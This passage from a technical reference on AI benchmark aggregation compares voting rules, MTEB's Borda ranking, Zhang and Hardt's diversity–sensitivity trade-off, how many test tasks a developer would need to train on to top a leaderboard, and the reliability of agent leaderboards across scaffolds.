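| Borda | One point for each model beaten on each task |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on |
| Threshold | The model with the fewest last places wins; ties go to the one with the fewest places in the bottom two, and so on |
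| Baldwin | Remove the model with the lowest Borda count, recount, and repeat |
| Condorcet | The winner must beat every other model on a majority of tasks |
| Copeland | Number of models beaten by majority minus number lost to |
| Minimax | The model whose worst majority defeat is smallest wins |

They compared each rule's winner with the winner under the mean on GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE (a suite of 11 video tasks). Two of the rules gave a different result on GLUE, seven on SuperGLUE and three on VALUE. On SuperGLUE, the mean ranked ERNIE first, but the Condorcet rule produced no winner and Minimax produced a tie between ERNIE and the human baseline. Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland ranked the human baseline first alone.

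Humans did well under Plurality and Dowdall because they were the best on several tasks, even where their average was unremarkable. On GLUE they rose from fifteenth to second. But a Plurality ranking can easily change when tasks are added. The GLUE leader and the human baseline had two points each, so one new task on which either came first would have put it ahead of the other. Most models had few points or none, and Plurality left 25 of the 30 entries tied.

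The three changes on VALUE depend on missing results. The human baseline had scores on only six of the 11 tasks, and humans won under Copeland, Minimax and Condorcet, which compare two entries only on tasks where both have a score. Without the human entry, all the rules agreed with the mean. If a model beat humans on at least one of the six tasks humans had scores on, adding human results for the other five could reverse that comparison, because the model could then reach the six wins it needs for a majority of 11.

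Rofin and colleagues report that Borda count and the mean correlate at 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE, much lower than Colombo and colleagues report. The SuperGLUE figure conflicts with Rofin and colleagues' own finding that both rules put the same five of the 22 models at the top and the same seven at the bottom. The rules therefore agree on the order of at least 155 of the 231 pairs, so Kendall's tau must be at least about 0.34. Colombo and colleagues' value of 0.91 is more credible.

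Rofin and colleagues tested two changes related to adding or removing whole tasks, though they did not test that directly. In one experiment, they started with two randomly chosen models, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of those already ranked. They averaged the counts over 50 runs.

| Rule | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
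| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.76 | 0.90 |
| Minimax | 2.94 | 1.14 |
| Plurality | 5.26 | 1.98 |
| Borda | 7.96 | 5.38 |
| Dowdall | 9.10 | 4.24 |

New models can be added one at a time 28 times on GLUE and 20 times on SuperGLUE. Under Borda count, more than a quarter of these additions changed the order of the existing models, so violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives were common in practice.

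In the other experiment, Rofin and colleagues deleted random scores and compared the top seven models before and after. Copeland was the most stable rule on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and Minimax was the least stable on VALUE, where the models had similar scores. To calculate a mean, they filled each gap with a median value, which can pull a strong model towards the middle. This substitution may partly explain the mean's poorer result.

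Changing the task weights could make 10 of the 22 models on SuperGLUE Condorcet winners. T5, for example, would become one if BoolQ and MultiRC each had half the total weight. The other 12 models, including RoBERTa, could not become Condorcet winners under any weighting of the existing tasks, only if new tasks with different results were added.

### MTEB: more languages and a Borda count

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large leaderboard, adopted Borda count because of this research. It tests models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a search engine, for instance, can use to find texts with similar meanings. MTEB began with 58 tasks, and most of its language coverage came from machine-translated tasks and tasks that match sentences with their translations. In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to more than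 500 tasks in over 250 languages and built several suites from it. Citing Colombo and colleagues, they rank models by Borda count because they consider it more robust for comparing language systems.

The new languages changed which models led. On the English suite, GritLM-7B (7 billion parameters) outperforms multilingual-e5-large-instruct (560 million). The table gives each model's rank by Borda count, with its mean score in brackets.

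| Model | Multilingual (132 tasks) | Europe (74 tasks) | Indic (23 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 1 (63.2) | 2 (62.2) | 1 (70.2) |
| GritLM-7B | 2 (60.9) | 1 (63.0) | 5 (60.2) |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 3 (60.3) | 3 (61.7) | 6 (60.0) |
| multilingual-e5-large | 4 (58.6) | 4 (58.5) | 2 (66.4) |

Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct build on Mistral 7B, which was trained mostly on English text, while the two smaller models build on XLM-R, which was designed to cover 100 languages. All four were fine-tuned on similarly multilingual data. The smaller models' advantage was largest in languages with fewer than 300 million speakers, which fits this explanation.

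The mean also puts multilingual-e5-large-instruct first on the multilingual and Indic suites, so Borda count did not produce this reversal. The two rules disagree further down the rankings. On the multilingual suite, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth by Borda count, one place above multilingual-e5-small, although its mean is 3.5 points lower. Multilingual-mpnet-base averaged 39.8 on retrieval, where the four leading models all scored above 54. Such large deficits lower the mean heavily but move a model down only a few places on each task.

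The multilingual leader's position is fairly safe. It has 117 Borda points more than GritLM-7B, and with twelve models a new task can change that gap by 11 points at most. To overtake it, GritLM-7B would need at least 11 new tasks on which it came first and the leader came last. On the European suite, GritLM-7B leads by no more than 32 points, so as few as three new tasks could reverse the order if it came last on them and the second-placed model came first.

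Even when every task counts equally, the organisers still control the weights through their choice of tasks. Of the 132 multilingual tasks, 43 are classification and only 18 are retrieval. GritLM-7B is the best model on retrieval, so a suite with more retrieval tasks would have favoured it. Enevoldsen and colleagues limited repetition by removing tasks whose results they could predict from the others, while keeping a range of languages and kinds of task.

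For the English suite, Enevoldsen and colleagues separated two causes of change that Hugging Face had not separated on its own leaderboard. They first replaced each task with a faster version, and the new ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.97 with the old one. After they also cut the suite from 56 tasks to about 40, rho was 0.90. Three small English models did worse on the new suite, probably because their training data included MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two of the removed tasks.

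### Tasks that vote together

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, examined how much repetition remained. They used the multilingual leaderboard's December 2025 results for openly available models whose developers reported no training on the tasks. They grouped tasks whose scores correlated above 0.9 and made three sets of tasks, drawing one task from each group for each set. They then ranked the models using 15 combinations of aggregation and weighting rules.

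In English clustering, which tests whether a model places texts on the same topic close together, five of the nine tasks were near-duplicates that formed a single group, so the group had five of the nine votes under a plain Borda count. The resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.45 to 0.72 with the official leaderboard, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 across languages for matching sentences with their translations. Borda count prevents a single task from dominating because of its scale, but a large group of similar tasks can still dominate because each task gets a vote.

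Larger models had by then taken the lead in many languages. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues classed only one model, the 8-billion-parameter llama-embed-nemotron-8b, as robust across kinds of task in all five languages they studied closely. Its developers had trained it on varied multilingual data, so its result supports Enevoldsen and colleagues' explanation that the earlier 7-billion-parameter models had fallen behind because of their training languages rather than their size. However, the evidence for robustness is limited outside English. German, Spanish and Hindi each had only one clustering task, so the clustering rankings in those languages could not be tested against a different selection of tasks.

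### How many tasks a developer must train on

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks whose test data a developer would have to train each model on to bring it to first place on a leaderboard. They assumed that training gives the model a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. Their data covered 22 models on the 57 MMLU subjects in HELM and 4,507 models on the 24 parts of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) in the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the median number of tasks.

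| Models | Mean score | Median score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| MMLU, top quarter by mean score | 6.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 21 |
| BBH, all | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| BBH, top quarter by mean score | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

The values of 12 and 29 for pairwise majority follow from the rule. A model that comes first on half the tasks cannot lose to any rival on a majority of them, so training on 12 of 24 tasks, or 29 of 57, is always enough. The same limit applies to the median score under these assumptions, because perfect scores on half the tasks raise a model's median to the maximum.

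The mean win rate is harder to manipulate than the mean score because the leader is already close to the highest possible value. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons on ordinary tasks and all of them on tasks it has trained on. To pass a leader with a mean win rate of 0.95, it must train on 22 of 24 tasks, which gives it (22 + 2 × 0.5)/24, or about 0.96. With mean scores, the leader is further from the maximum, so the model needs fewer tasks. If the leader averages 75 points out of 100 and the model 50, perfect scores on 12 of the 24 tasks bring it level.

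Models near the top need training on fewer tasks to reach first place under either rule, and their developers have the most to gain. The win rate's advantage is also less clear when a developer trains on only a few tasks. On BBH, training on at most five tasks would bring 0.98 percent of models to first place under the mean, 0.49 percent under the win rate and 0.33 percent under pairwise majority. The intervals for the last two overlap widely.

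Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks under Borda count is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little practical protection, because their calculations for both suites, including the statistical tests, took no more than two hours on a laptop.

These figures assume that the list of models stays fixed. The win rate is much easier to manipulate if a developer can add models. Suppose a developer trains model B on 29 of the 57 MMLU subjects. B comes first on those, with the leader A second, and finishes ten places below A on the other 28. A is ahead by 28 × 10 − 29 = 251 Borda points. The developer then submits weaker copies of B that rank just below it on every subject. On the 29 trained subjects, each copy loses to B but beats A, so B gains 29 points on A. On the other 28, the copies don't change the gap because A and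 B both beat them. Nine copies give B 261 points, enough to overtake A. The copies would not help B under the mean score. Under pairwise majority, B already beats A without them because it wins on 29 of the 57 subjects.

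## Zhang and Hardt's trade-off between diversity and stability

The copies in the last example help B only because the 57 subjects disagree about A and B. If every subject had ranked A above B and B above its copies, adding copies could not have changed the order. For 18 existing benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks disagree, which they call diversity, and how far a change that should not matter can move the ranking, which they call sensitivity. The more diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive, and they concluded that organisers who want varied tasks have to accept a less stable ranking.

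Zhang and Hardt call a change irrelevant if it doesn't affect how the existing models compare on any single task. Arrow's theorem inspired both measures, but the theorem is not quantitative and does not cover mean scores.

### Measuring how much the tasks disagree

A model's ranks on the n tasks add up to its rank sum. If all tasks agree, the best of m models has a rank sum of n and the worst has n × m. If the tasks disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the rank sums lie closer together. The definition is

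diversity = 1 − 12S / (n² × (m³ − m))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank sums and the average rank sum. The fraction is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which equals 1 when all tasks rank the models identically.

With three models and three tasks, n² × (m³ − m) is 9 × 24 = 216, so diversity is 1 − S/18. The average rank sum is 6.

| Rankings on the three tasks | Rank sums of A, B and C | S | Diversity |
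|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, ABC | 3, 6, 9 | 18 | 0 |
| ABC, ABC, ACB | 3, 7, 8 | 14 | 0.22 |
| ABC, ABC, BCA | 5, 5, 8 | 6 | 0.67 |
| ABC, BCA, CAB | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, A comes first twice and last once, so its rank sum is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. B also has 5 and C has 8. The squared differences from 6 are 1, 1 and 4.

Zhang and Hardt describe a diversity of 1 as the value for random rankings, but that is only approximately true, and only for large suites. Unrelated rankings on n tasks have an average diversity of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three tasks, 0.83 for six and 0.99 for 100. A value of exactly 1 requires equal rank sums, as in the majority cycle in the last row. Without ties, diversity also determines the average Spearman's rho between two tasks:

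average rho = 1 − diversity × n / (n − 1)

This version is easier to compare across suites of different lengths, because unrelated rankings have an average rho of about 0 however many tasks there are.

### Label noise as a change of weights

For benchmarks that rank by mean score, the irrelevant change is label noise. Suppose the organisers keep a share α of a task's answer key and replace the rest with random labels. Every model then scores at chance level on the affected items, so

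new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × chance level

The second term is the same for all models, so it cannot affect their order. The ranking depends only on the weighted sum α₁ × (score on task 1) + … + αₙ × (score on task n). In this calculation, adding label noise has the same effect on the ranking as changing the tasks' weights.

Suppose model A scores 80 and 60 on two tasks with four answer options, and model B scores 70 and 65. A leads by 70 to 67.5 on average. If the organisers randomise 60 percent of the labels on the first task, A's score there falls to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25 = 47 and B's falls to 43. A still leads on the first task, but B now leads on average, by 54 to 53.5.

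Zhang and Hardt let each weight range from a floor to 1. The floor is 0.01, or lower if the standard deviation of the scores on one task is more than 100 times that on another. A benchmark's sensitivity is the largest pair disagreement rate between the original ranking and any ranking that these weights can produce. Zhang and Hardt also report the maximum rank change (MRC).

For a single pair, we can work out exactly when some permitted weighting reverses the order. Let P be the sum of A's margins on the tasks where A is ahead, and Q the sum of B's margins on the tasks where B is ahead. A leads overall if P is larger than Q. The worst weights for A put the floor on the tasks A wins and 1 on the tasks B wins, so B can overtake A if

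Q > floor × P

With a floor of 0.01, B's total margins need to be only slightly more than 1 percent of A's. Most pairs of good models would meet this condition if one could choose the weights separately for each pair. The measured sensitivity is lower because the same weights must apply to all pairs.

The calculation uses expected scores, so it understates how much harm the noise would do in practice. With 99 percent of the labels randomised, a 5-point gap shrinks to 0.05 points. If the task has 1,000 four-option items, luck alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the models' order on that task would be nearly random. Real label noise on this scale would be a relevant change, so the results are more informative as a test of how much a ranking depends on its weights.

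### Adding weaker models to a win-rate ranking

For benchmarks that rank by mean win rate, the irrelevant change is adding models. Zhang and Hardt take the top 20 percent of the models on a leaderboard and rank them by their win rates against each other only. They then look for the subset of the remaining 80 percent that changes the order of the top models the most when added to the comparison.

Adding a weak model can reverse the order of two strong ones if it beats one of them on more tasks than it beats the other. HELM's accuracy ranking in this study covers 16 tasks and 67 models, with 13 in the top group and 54 weaker models that could be added. Suppose model A has five more wins than model B within the top group but comes last of all 67 models on one task. If B beats the weaker models on all 16 tasks and A beats them on the other 15, each added model gives B one more win than A, so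 six additions put B ahead. Because of its one bad result, A loses at most 12 wins within the top group but up to 66 on the full list.

In Zhang and Hardt's illustration, adding the chosen weaker models to the comparison reorders HELM's 13 leading models, which include Llama 2 (70B), text-davinci-002 and Mistral. Many of the 13 change rank, even though the tasks and the models' results on them are unchanged.

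The procedure can miss violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It checks only the top 20 percent and can add only models already on the leaderboard, so a sensitivity of 0 would not prove that future entries cannot change the order.

### Searching for the largest change

Zhang and Hardt use gradient descent, which improves a solution by repeated small steps in the direction that helps most, because trying every combination of weights or every subset of models would take too long. A set of 54 models has about 18 quadrillion subsets. Gradient descent does not work on rankings directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the order of the models unchanged, so there is no way to tell which direction is better.

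They therefore replace the number of reversed pairs with a quantity that changes smoothly. For every pair in which A originally led B, they take A's lead under the new weights, or 0 if that lead is negative, and add up the results. The program then adjusts the weights to minimize this total. It keeps the sum of the weights fixed, since otherwise it could shrink all the leads by shrinking all the weights.

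For win rates, each weaker model is either included or excluded, so the choice can't be adjusted gradually. The program instead gives each of these models a probability of inclusion, draws a random subset, and uses the result to adjust the probabilities. At the end, it includes the models whose probability is above one half.

The results are lower bounds on the true sensitivity. Every reordering the program finds comes from permitted weights or models, but a better search might find a larger one. One reason is that the smooth total counts points rather than pairs. If some weights shrink a 10-point lead to 4 and others reverse a 1-point lead, the total falls by 6 in the first case and by 1 in the second, although only the second changes the ranking. Another reason the reported MRC is a lower bound is that the program does not search for the weights that move a single model furthest.

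BenchBench, the software package that accompanies the study, tries two versions of the smooth total by default and keeps whichever result is larger. It can also return the weights it found, which organisers could use to see which tasks their ranking depends on most.

### Results for mean-score benchmarks

The seven benchmarks in this group are GLUE, SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU, MTEB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark and the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the six tasks left after Hugging Face removed DROP. Zhang and Hardt added two artificial benchmarks to mark the extremes. Constant is one task with random scores, copied 100 times, and Random is 100 tasks with unrelated random scores.

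Diversity correlated at 0.96 with sensitivity measured by pair disagreement and at 0.77 with sensitivity measured by MRC. The study's text gives exact values for three of the benchmarks. The table adds the average rho between tasks and the number of places that the MRC represents.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Average rho | Pair disagreement | MRC | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
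| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 85 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 9 places |

In the extreme case of the Open LLM Leaderboard, some set of permitted weights reverses the order of 54 percent of model pairs, so the new ranking agrees with the old one slightly less than a random ranking would on average. One model moves 85 places on a list of 100. The average rho for the six tasks is close to 0, so a model's rank on one task barely predicts its rank on another.

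Zhang and Hardt suggest two reasons for the difference from GLUE and SuperGLUE. The Open LLM Leaderboard's tasks cover more varied abilities, from common sense to maths, whereas GLUE consists mainly of classifying text and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The leaderboard also had few entry requirements, so it attracted more unusual models.

GLUE shows how much the two measures of sensitivity can differ. One model moves 62 places, but only 11 percent of the pairs change order, so most models must keep nearly the same neighbours. GLUE is also an exception to the study's statement that greater diversity "always" brings higher sensitivity. It is slightly more diverse than SuperGLUE but has a slightly lower pair disagreement. The gap of 0.01 is too small to matter much, particularly between two lower bounds, but it does mean that the relationship only tends to hold.

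### The ImageNet control

If weights that differ by a factor of 100 could upset any ranking, high sensitivity would not distinguish one suite from another. To rule this out, Zhang and Hardt built an artificial suite from ImageNet, a single image-recognition test. They randomly divided its 1,000 image classes into 20 tasks of 50 classes each and ranked 112 models. The tasks differ in content but test the same skill, and the average of the 20 scores equals the usual ImageNet accuracy.

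The ranking barely changed. Its sensitivity, averaged over five random divisions, was the lowest except for Constant's. Extreme weights therefore cause large reorderings only if the tasks also rank the models differently.

The control includes all 112 models, while the Open LLM Leaderboard's result uses only the top 100 of thousands. Models near the top of a long list tend to have similar averages, which makes them easier to reorder under any weights. Repeating the ImageNet test with only the best of a much larger group of models would show how much this selection matters.

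### Results for win-rate benchmarks

Of the eleven win-rate benchmarks, three are HELM's rankings by accuracy, fairness and robustness. Seven are from HEIM, HELM's counterpart for text-to-image models, and one is BigCode, which tests programming in three languages. Across these eleven benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.61 with pair disagreement and at 0.50 with MRC.

More than half of the benchmarks had an MRC of at least 0.5, but this can be a small change in rank when few models are compared. HEIM has only 26 models, so its top group has five, and an MRC of 0.5 means that one model moved two places. In HELM's group of 13, the same MRC would require a move of six places. HEIM's automatic rating of aesthetics, the most prominent example in the study, has an MRC of 0.5 and a pair disagreement of 0.4, which is four of the ten pairs.

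Zhang and Hardt attribute the lower correlations partly to missing results. Calculating diversity requires a rank for every model on every task, so they used similar models to estimate the missing ranks, and these estimates may be wrong. The correlations may also be lower because Zhang and Hardt calculated diversity from all models but sensitivity only from changes in the top 20 percent. If the same models are weak on every task but the best models rank differently from task to task, diversity would be low but sensitivity could still be high.

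The correlations are also less certain than they would be for eleven independent benchmarks, because the seven HEIM rankings cover the same 26 models and the three HELM rankings cover the same 67. Even if all eleven were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about 0.02 to 0.89 for pair disagreement and from −0.14 to 0.85 for MRC.

The artificial Random benchmark lies far from the trend in this group. It has 1,000 models, so the search for models that reorder the top ten has 990 candidates. Zhang and Hardt infer that win-rate rankings could become less stable as leaderboards add models. Rofin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found frequent reorderings under Borda count, even though they added models in random order instead of searching for those that would change the ranking most.

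### What the artificial benchmarks do to the correlation

Zhang and Hardt fit their trend lines to all the points, including Constant and Random, but do not say whether their correlation coefficients also include these two. Including them could change the coefficients a lot, because Constant has a diversity and a sensitivity of 0 by design and Random is at or near the opposite end of both scales.

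Suppose seven real suites have diversities evenly spaced from 0.35 to 0.65, and sensitivities that average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and no correlation with diversity. Adding two artificial benchmarks, one with 0 on both measures and one with a diversity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, raises the correlation from 0 to 0.88.

The real mean-score results differ from this example. The Open LLM Leaderboard has far higher values than GLUE and SuperGLUE on both diversity and pair disagreement, so some association would probably remain without the artificial benchmarks. But it would depend heavily on that one leaderboard. The scores are public and BenchBench includes code to reproduce the figures, so one could quickly check this by recalculating the correlations without Constant and Random, and then without the Open LLM Leaderboard.

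### Why the top 100 models disagree so much

Zhang and Hardt limited the Open LLM Leaderboard to its top 100 models to exclude unreliable entries. This is understandable, but it also makes the tasks' rankings differ more. Among models with nearly the same average, those that score higher on one task must score lower on another, so selecting models by their average weakens the correlation between tasks or makes it negative.

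The effect can be large. Suppose 3,000 models have normally distributed scores on six tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two tasks. Among the 100 models with the highest averages, the correlation falls to about zero. That is close to the average rho of 0.02 implied by the leaderboard's diversity of 0.82. The rankings on the six tasks may therefore have been fairly similar across the whole leaderboard, even though they were almost unrelated among its top 100 models.

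MMLU's results come from 100 top models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while GLUE's and SuperGLUE's also include weaker models. The choice of models, rather than the tasks, may therefore explain part of the contrast between the leaderboard and the older suites. Calculating diversity and sensitivity for 100 random models from the leaderboard would separate the two explanations.

The high figures are still relevant to readers interested only in the leading models, because they compare models near the top, and the order of those models did depend strongly on the weights. The selection is a problem mainly for the claim that varied tasks caused the instability.

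### Weights of 100 to 1, and of 2 to 1

One objection is that no organiser would count one task 100 times as much as another. Sensitivity is also a worst case, because the program chooses the weights after seeing all the scores, to reverse as many pairs as it can. Organisers usually choose weights for other reasons.

Zhang and Hardt answer the first part of this objection by raising the minimum share of labels that the organisers must keep on each task. With a minimum of 10 percent, weights differ by at most 10 to 1, and the MRC of the seven real suites still ranges from 0.18 to 0.71. With a minimum of 50 percent, no task counts more than twice as much as another, but the Open LLM Leaderboard still has a pair disagreement of 0.13 and an MRC of 0.45. This means that about 640 of the 4,950 pairs change order and one model moves 45 places.

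Weight ratios of 2 to 1 are well within normal practice. Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gave its heaviest component three times the weight of its lightest, and Hugging Face's normalisation doubled the gaps on one subtask without announcing new weights. The Open LLM Leaderboard with a floor of one half was also about as unstable as SuperGLUE with a floor of 0.01, at least by pair disagreement.

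The second part of the objection still holds, because weights chosen to disrupt the ranking most are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary weights, even at 2 to 1. A typical reweighting would reverse fewer pairs, but the study does not show how many fewer because it contains no results for weights drawn at random. The published figures are more useful to someone worried that a biased organiser could choose the tasks or weights to favour a particular model.

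### A regularity with a definition behind it

The study's title calls the trade-off inherent, and Zhang and Hardt have since described it more broadly. BenchBench's documentation claims it "for all multi-task benchmarks", and *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where both researchers worked, also describes such benchmarks as inherently subject to it. The evidence is narrower, consisting of correlations across 18 benchmarks without a proof that more diversity always means more sensitivity.

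One end of the trade-off follows from the definitions. If all tasks rank the models identically, no weaker model beats a stronger one on any task, so no change of weights can reverse a pair. A diversity of 0 therefore guarantees a sensitivity of 0. For mean scores, the reverse is almost true. As the floor approaches 0, the condition Q > floor × P holds for every pair in which each model wins at least one task, so a suite is completely stable only if its tasks never rank two models in opposite orders. The definitions therefore account for some of the observed correlation.

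With a fixed floor, a diverse suite can still be stable. Suppose four models have the following scores.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90.0 |
| B | 60 | 90.1 |
| C | 30 | 90.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The two tasks rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and diversity is 0.4. But even if task 1 has a weight of only 0.01, A's 30-point lead over B counts for 0.3, which is more than B's 0.1-point lead on task 2. B likewise stays ahead of C, and no permitted weights change the ranking. Extending the pattern from three such models to 28, with D still last on both tasks, raises diversity to 0.9 while sensitivity remains 0.

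This happens because diversity depends only on ranks, while a mean-score ranking also depends on margins. Real suites are rarely as extreme as the example, but milder versions are common. On a saturated task, the leading models may rank completely differently than on other tasks, while the gaps between their scores are too small to affect the average. Such a task adds to diversity but has little effect on the order of the leading models unless its weight is very high.

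The correlations also compare different suites. GLUE and the Open LLM Leaderboard differ in their models, age and entry rules as well as in task diversity. The correlations do not show what happens to a single suite when its organisers replace a familiar kind of task with an unfamiliar one.

### From changed weights to added tasks

The sensitivity test for mean scores changes the weights of tasks already in the suite, and the test for win rates adds models. Neither test adds a task, so to apply the results to new tasks, one has to relate these changes to adding a task.

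For mean scores, raising a task's weight from 0.01 to 1 while the others stay at 1 has nearly the same effect as adding the task, because a weight of 0.01 is close to 0, which would exclude it. In the opening example of this reference, A leads B by 8 points in total over four tasks, and B leads by 15 on the fifth. A's total lead is 8 − 0.15 = 7.85 points when the fifth task has a weight of 0.01, but B leads by 7 when that weight is 1. The search starts from equal weights and lowers some of them, which corresponds to removing tasks, but the disagreement between two rankings is the same in either direction.

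The true sensitivity of a suite is therefore nearly always at least as large as the disagreement caused by adding any one of its tasks to the others. It can be much larger, because the permitted weights can also lower several tasks at once by different amounts. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the weights could make the ranking depend almost entirely on one of the six tasks. Adding a sixth task to five is a much smaller change, so the disagreement of 0.54 does not predict the effect of a single addition.

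There is no such connection for win rates. Adding models changes how much each task counts in comparing a given pair, but adds no new evidence about that pair. The HELM result therefore shows that the order of the top models depends on which other models are included, but not how a seventeenth scenario would have affected that order.

In an appendix, Zhang and Hardt report a further experiment in which they did change the set of tasks. They drew up to 1,000 random subsets of one to six tasks from each suite, ranked the models on each subset, and recorded the ranking closest to the ranking on all tasks. The most diverse suites, the Open LLM Leaderboard and HEIM's automatic rating of image quality, needed the most tasks to come close to their full rankings. The result for the Open LLM Leaderboard is notable because the suite has only six tasks, so a subset of five already contains most of them.

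The experiment records only the closest ranking, so it shows how well a carefully chosen subset could replace the whole suite, but not how much the ranking typically changes when a task is added. Zhang and Hardt acknowledge that the result also depends on the length of the suite. A direct test would calculate one suite's ranking, diversity and sensitivity before and after each of many additions. Organisers could run this test on their own results with BenchBench, which accepts any table of models and tasks.

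### Stable rankings of similar tasks

The study might seem to favour suites of similar tasks, because these are the most stable. *Position* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It recommends that organisers report the limits of their results instead of building larger benchmarks, because tasks in one suite are so often related.

The two arguments concern different kinds of stability. Zhang and Hardt reweight tasks already in the suite, and similar tasks give the same ranking under almost any weights. *Position* considers how well the ranking holds for tasks outside the suite. A suite of twenty near-copies of a reading test would have a diversity close to 0 and would easily pass the reweighting test, but its ranking would be weak evidence of how the same models rank in maths.

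Similar tasks can even delay a justified reversal. If A leads B by 1 point on each of the twenty reading tests, B has to win a new maths task by more than 20 points to overtake A. With a single reading test, a margin of more than 1 point would be enough. The longer suite looks more stable only because it counts the same ability twenty times.

Lowering sensitivity is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a task that disagrees with the others. Zhang and Hardt make the same point with their Constant benchmark, which is perfectly stable but contains only one task's worth of information. Varied tasks may make the order of two models depend more on the weights, but they can also make that order a better predictor of results on further tasks. On agent leaderboards, greater breadth raises reliability.

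## Agent leaderboards: when more tasks help and when they do not

Agent leaderboards rank models on multi-step work with tools, such as repairing software, searching the web or changing a customer's flight. A model does this work through a scaffold, the software that tracks progress, gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues estimated how stable these rankings would be with other items, tasks and scaffolds. The paper uses "task" for a single item and "benchmark" for what this report calls a task, so its subtitle, *More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix an Agent Leaderboard*, refers to adding items.

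The analysis covered 30,859 runs on 22 tasks. Nine of the tasks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) described HAL's first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and cost about $40,000. HAL has since grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The other 13 tasks come from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult items that Shi, Lin and colleagues selected from 29 tasks (*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, 2026).

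### The same models in another scaffold

Shi and colleagues ran nine models on Harbor-Index in two scaffolds each. One was Terminus-2, which works with any model. The other was the developer's own scaffold, or Claude Code if the study didn't include one from that developer. The table shows the percentage of items that each of six models solved.

| Model | Developer's scaffold or Claude Code | Terminus-2 |
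|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3.7 | 6.1 |

The three leading models keep their order. MiniMax M3 is behind Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code but ahead of both in Terminus-2. This reversal is weak evidence of a real difference, because one item is worth 1.2 points. Comparing models across scaffolds is riskier. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved one more item than GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.5 leads by several items when both use Terminus-2.

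*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for three models on the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. Its success rate varied by up to 27 percentage points across scaffolds. Some models were only one item apart, so the exact order in each scaffold is uncertain here too.

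In a larger experiment with eight models on 54 tasks, Shi and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. After adjusting for task difficulty, the models' average effects spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the scaffolds'. Model rankings can still reverse between scaffolds that differ little on average. For example, if model A scores 60 in one scaffold and 50 in another, and model B scores 50 and 60, both scaffolds average 55, but the order of the models reverses.

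### Splitting the variance

Hardy and colleagues separated these effects with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Each run either succeeds or fails, and they modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of effects. The following sources affect a ranking of models.

| Symbol | Source of variation | What reduces its influence |
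|---|---|---|
| M | Lasting differences between models | Nothing; this is the signal |
| T | Some models do better on particular tasks | More tasks |
| S | Some models do better in particular scaffolds | More scaffolds |
| R | A scaffold suits a model on some tasks only | More tasks or scaffolds |
| I | Some models do better on particular items | More items |
| E | Remaining variation, including luck | More items or scaffolds |

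For t tasks with k items each, and s scaffolds that every model uses, the reliability of the ranking is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s) + I/(t × k) + E/(t × k × s))

The terms after M in the denominator are the errors that could reorder the models if someone built a new suite of the same kind. The denominator excludes the effect of a difficult item or a weak scaffold that lowers every model's log-odds equally, because that effect does not change the order. It can be excluded only if all models face the same items and scaffolds.

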